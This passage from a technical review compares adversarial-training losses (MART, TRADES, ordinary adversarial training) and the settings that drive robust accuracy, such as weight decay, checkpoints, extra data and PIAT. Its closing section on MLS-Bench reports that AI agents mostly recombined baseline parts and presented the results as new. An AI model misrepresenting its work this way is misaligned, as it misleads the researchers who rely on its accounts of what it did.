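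The newest comparison comes from Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*. They trained every model for 100 epochs with a weight decay of 0.0005, but their training details include no checkpoint rule, so the table leaves their figures out. On CIFAR-10, the order under AutoAttack was the same for both networks:

- With a ResNet-18, TRADES scored 46.98%, MART 45.88% and ordinary adversarial training 44.28%. Their clean accuracies were 84.02%, 81.92% and 85.04%.
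- With a WideResNet-34-10, the AutoAttack scores were 49.33%, 48.51% and 48.18%, and the clean accuracies were 86.39%, 86.79% and 87.57%.

The paper reports identical results for one rival method under two different losses. This looks like a copying error that doesn't involve the baselines, but it is a reason to treat the paper's results with some caution.

MART does better on some other datasets. On Tiny-ImageNet, Gonçalves and colleagues measured 16.92% accuracy under AutoAttack for MART with the smaller network, compared with 16.42% for ordinary adversarial training and 14.80% for TRADES. MART also led with the larger network. On SVHN, Liu and colleagues found MART 0.4 points ahead of TRADES and 4.0 points ahead of ordinary adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, however, TRADES led MART in three of the four comparisons in these two papers.

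Zou and colleagues expected MART to help most on harder datasets, where models misclassify more training images. The results on Tiny-ImageNet, where clean accuracy is only about 50%, fit that expectation. The CIFAR-100 results do not, and neither do those on SVHN, where MART gains the most over ordinary adversarial training even though clean accuracy exceeds 90%.

### PGD and AutoAttack still disagree about MART

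Tack et al., Liu et al. and Gonçalves et al. each trained two networks on CIFAR-10 with both MART and TRADES, giving six comparisons under PGD-20 and AutoAttack. Under PGD-20, MART ranges from 0.1 points behind TRADES to 1.3 points ahead. Under AutoAttack, it is behind in all six comparisons, by 0.6 to 2.6 points. The choice of attack therefore affects which loss looks better, even when the training settings are identical.

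MART also has the largest gap between PGD-20 and AutoAttack in every comparison. The gap is 4.5 to 8.1 points for MART and 3.4 to 5.6 for TRADES. The two differ less here than among the released models, where MART's gap was at least twice as large, but the problem isn't limited to the released checkpoints. These studies did not train MART without its boosted cross-entropy, so they can't show whether that component causes the gap.

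The gap can be much larger with other settings. Gowal and colleagues trained a very large network, a WideResNet-70-16, with MART and extra images. Its accuracy was 71.08% under PGD-20 but 60.63% under their stronger attacks.

Tack and colleagues saw a similar effect with their own method, which adds stronger image augmentation and a penalty on inconsistent predictions. For each training image, it creates two randomly augmented versions, attacks both, and penalizes differences between the model's outputs on them. These are the best-checkpoint results for the PreActResNet-18:

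| Loss, with the consistency method | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 57.53% | 49.05% |
| TRADES | 55.16% | 49.01% |
| MART | 60.48% | 48.95% |

Under PGD-20, MART leads TRADES by 5.3 points, almost exactly the same lead as in the original MART paper. Under AutoAttack, all three losses are within 0.1 points of each other.

These papers also chose checkpoints with PGD, which may put MART at a disadvantage. If PGD measures a MART model's robustness inaccurately, the checkpoint with the best PGD score may not be the most robust one. When Tack and colleagues tested MART on the smaller network without their consistency method, the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 score had 77.00% clean accuracy, while the last had 82.63%. Gowal and colleagues recommend using strong attacks to choose checkpoints as well as for the final test.

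Gowal and colleagues found another source of gradient masking: generating the training examples by maximizing the margin loss $z_{\max}-z_y$, even with cross-entropy as the training loss. The resulting model scored 54.72% under 40-step PGD with the margin loss and 48.79% under the stronger attacks, a drop of 5.9 points. A model trained on examples generated with cross-entropy dropped 3.1 points, from 53.87% to 50.80%. Training against margin-loss attacks seems to make the model resistant to that particular attack, though the margin loss is still a good choice for testing.

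### Weight decay, checkpoints and extra data

Several training settings matter more than the choice among these three losses. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* lists the settings of 21 papers, which used three different weight decays. Its experiments on a WideResNet-34-10 varied the weight decay of ordinary adversarial training and kept everything else fixed:

| Weight decay | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
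|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.87% | 46.43% |
| 0.0002 | 86.14% | 48.72% |
| 0.0005 | 86.07% | 52.19% |

Clean accuracy barely changes, so it gives no warning that the smaller weight decays cost up to 5.8 points of robust accuracy.

TRADES is similarly sensitive to weight decay. Raising it from 0.0002 to 0.0005 increased AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 from 50.94% to 53.83% and reduced clean accuracy from 84.50% to 84.04%. TRADES leads ordinary adversarial training by 2.2 points when both use 0.0002 and by 1.6 points when both use 0.0005. But it trails by 1.3 points if it uses 0.0002 and ordinary adversarial training uses 0.0005, so weight decay alone can reverse the ranking. The original MMA and FAT experiments both used 0.0002, so better settings might have improved their results, as well as those of any baselines trained with that value.

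The next table shows the gain in robust accuracy from each of three changes to the recipe. The first row comes from *Bag of Tricks*, the second from Tack and colleagues' results with WideResNet-34-10, and the third from Gowal and colleagues.

| Change | Adversarial training | TRADES | MART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay of 0.0005 instead of 0.0002 | 3.5 points | 2.9 points | Not tested |
| Best checkpoint instead of last | 5.6 points | 6.9 points | 5.7 points |
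| 500,000 extra images | 7.6 points | 7.5 points | 6.3 points |

By comparison, switching from ordinary adversarial training gained at most 1.8 points with TRADES and at most 1.1 with MART in the main comparison. Some of the gain in the last row may come from longer training, since the models with extra images also trained on more images in total.

Early stopping can also reverse the ranking of two losses. On Tack and colleagues' PreActResNet-18, MART is 3.0 points more robust than ordinary adversarial training under AutoAttack at the last checkpoint, but 0.9 points less robust at the best checkpoint.

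How much MART overfits also depends on the setup. In the original experiments on a WideResNet-34-10, its PGD-20 accuracy fell by 1.2 points between the best and last checkpoints. When Tack and colleagues trained the same architecture, it fell by 8.0 points, compared with 5.7 for ordinary adversarial training.

Without extra images, ordinary adversarial training can match TRADES with a slightly larger perturbation limit during training. Gowal and colleagues raised the limit from 8/255 to 9.6/255 and still tested at 8/255. Robust accuracy rose from 50.80% to 51.81%, within about 0.1 points of both TRADES and MART, and clean accuracy was 83.60%, higher than with either. With extra images, the larger limit gained only 0.4 points and left ordinary adversarial training 0.7 points behind TRADES. Averaging the parameters over the course of training helped about as much as switching to TRADES, adding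 1.4 points without extra images and 0.7 with them.

Label smoothing seems to improve robustness slightly in some settings. Ma and colleagues had found that it raised PGD accuracy without improving robustness, but in *Bag of Tricks* it raised AutoAttack accuracy by up to 0.7 points on a ResNet-18 and 0.8 on a WideResNet-34-10. This matters for ARoW because its loss includes label smoothing.

The shared settings may also have affected how MART ranked. Among the best-checkpoint results, MART came closest to TRADES on a small network in the experiments by Liu and colleagues, who used the weight decay from the original MART paper. Their study differs from that of Tack and colleagues in other ways, so this is only weak evidence. Tuning each loss separately within the same budget would be fairer, but it would require many more training runs.

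### Retraining MAIL and FAT

Few other methods in this family have been tested this way. Liu and colleagues also retrained MAIL, which weights images by their probability margins. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, its best checkpoint had 82.65% clean accuracy and 45.16% accuracy under AutoAttack, the latter 1.2 points below ordinary adversarial training. With a WideResNet-32-10, the deficit was 0.5 points. These deficits are close to those its inventors reported for MAIL-AT, and far smaller than the more than eight points that Kanai and colleagues measured. On SVHN, MAIL was 3.2 points more robust than ordinary adversarial training.

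The loss and the recipe can also interact. Liu and colleagues proposed parameter interpolation adversarial training (PIAT), which mixes the network's old and new parameters after each epoch and continues training from the mixture. After epoch $n$, the old parameters have a weight of

$$\lambda=\frac{n+1}{n+10}$$

This weight is 0.18 after the first epoch and 0.93 after epoch 120, so the network changes less and less from one epoch to the next. With a WideResNet-32-10 on CIFAR-10, PIAT changed the AutoAttack scores as follows:

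| Loss | Without PIAT | With PIAT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 47.78% | 48.35% |
| TRADES | 50.38% | 53.73% |
| MART | 49.58% | 52.84% |
| MAIL | 47.26% | 52.22% |

MAIL goes from slightly less robust than ordinary adversarial training to 3.9 points more robust. On CIFAR-100, however, MAIL with PIAT is 1.5 points less robust than ordinary adversarial training with PIAT. ARoW's results also depended on the training recipe, since its lead over TRADES disappeared without parameter averaging.

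*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* includes an independent test of FAT's early-stopped attack. On a ResNet-18, ordinary adversarial training had 82.52% clean accuracy and 48.51% accuracy under AutoAttack. FAT, tested with three schedules for lengthening the attack, raised clean accuracy by three to four points, to between 85.67% and 86.56%, but lowered AutoAttack accuracy by about two points, to between 45.96% and 46.60%. PGD-10 accuracy fell by less than one point, so testing with PGD-10 alone would miss most of the loss of robustness.

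### What produced the highest scores

Gowal and colleagues combined the most useful settings from their experiments into one recipe. They used the TRADES loss, parameter averaging, the smooth activation function Swish/SiLU, and a WideResNet-70-16 with 267 million parameters, compared with 36 million in their baseline. The best model reached 57.20% accuracy under AutoAttack without extra images and 65.88% with them. Both were records in 2020, up from 53.74% and 59.53%.

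The model trained on CIFAR-10 alone was more robust than the released MART model, which used 500,000 additional images and scored 56.29%. Network size was only part of the reason, since the recipe still beat the previous records with networks of the same size, by 3.1 points without extra images and 3.3 with them. In the earlier comparison, replacing ordinary adversarial training with TRADES added only about one point.

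The current RobustBench leader, at 73.71%, also relies on a very large network and generated images.

### A benchmark that fixes the recipe for AI agents

*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of a common recipe to methods that AI agents invent. In each of its 140 tasks, an agent tries to improve one component of a machine-learning system, such as the training loss, and can edit only that component. Shared settings, such as the number of epochs and the batch size, stay fixed, and a limit on model size prevents an agent from gaining points with a larger network. Lyu and colleagues accept a task only if the existing methods reproduce their published performance in the same code. An agent has up to 20 actions, including three test runs, and sees the full code of the baselines.

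Eight of the tasks concern trustworthy machine learning, which here covers robust training, attacks, privacy and the removal of learned data. On each measurement, the worst baseline scores 0 and the best baseline scores 50. The best human methods averaged 45.6 on these eight tasks. The five AI models tested on the full benchmark averaged between 26.2 and 39.4, with GPT-5.4 the highest. All five were released by May 2026 and have since been superseded.

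These averages cover the whole group, so they don't measure success at robust training specifically. Across the benchmark, human experts found that agents mostly recombined parts of the baselines and presented the result as new. Truly new components were rare, and the agents usually didn't explain why those components should help.
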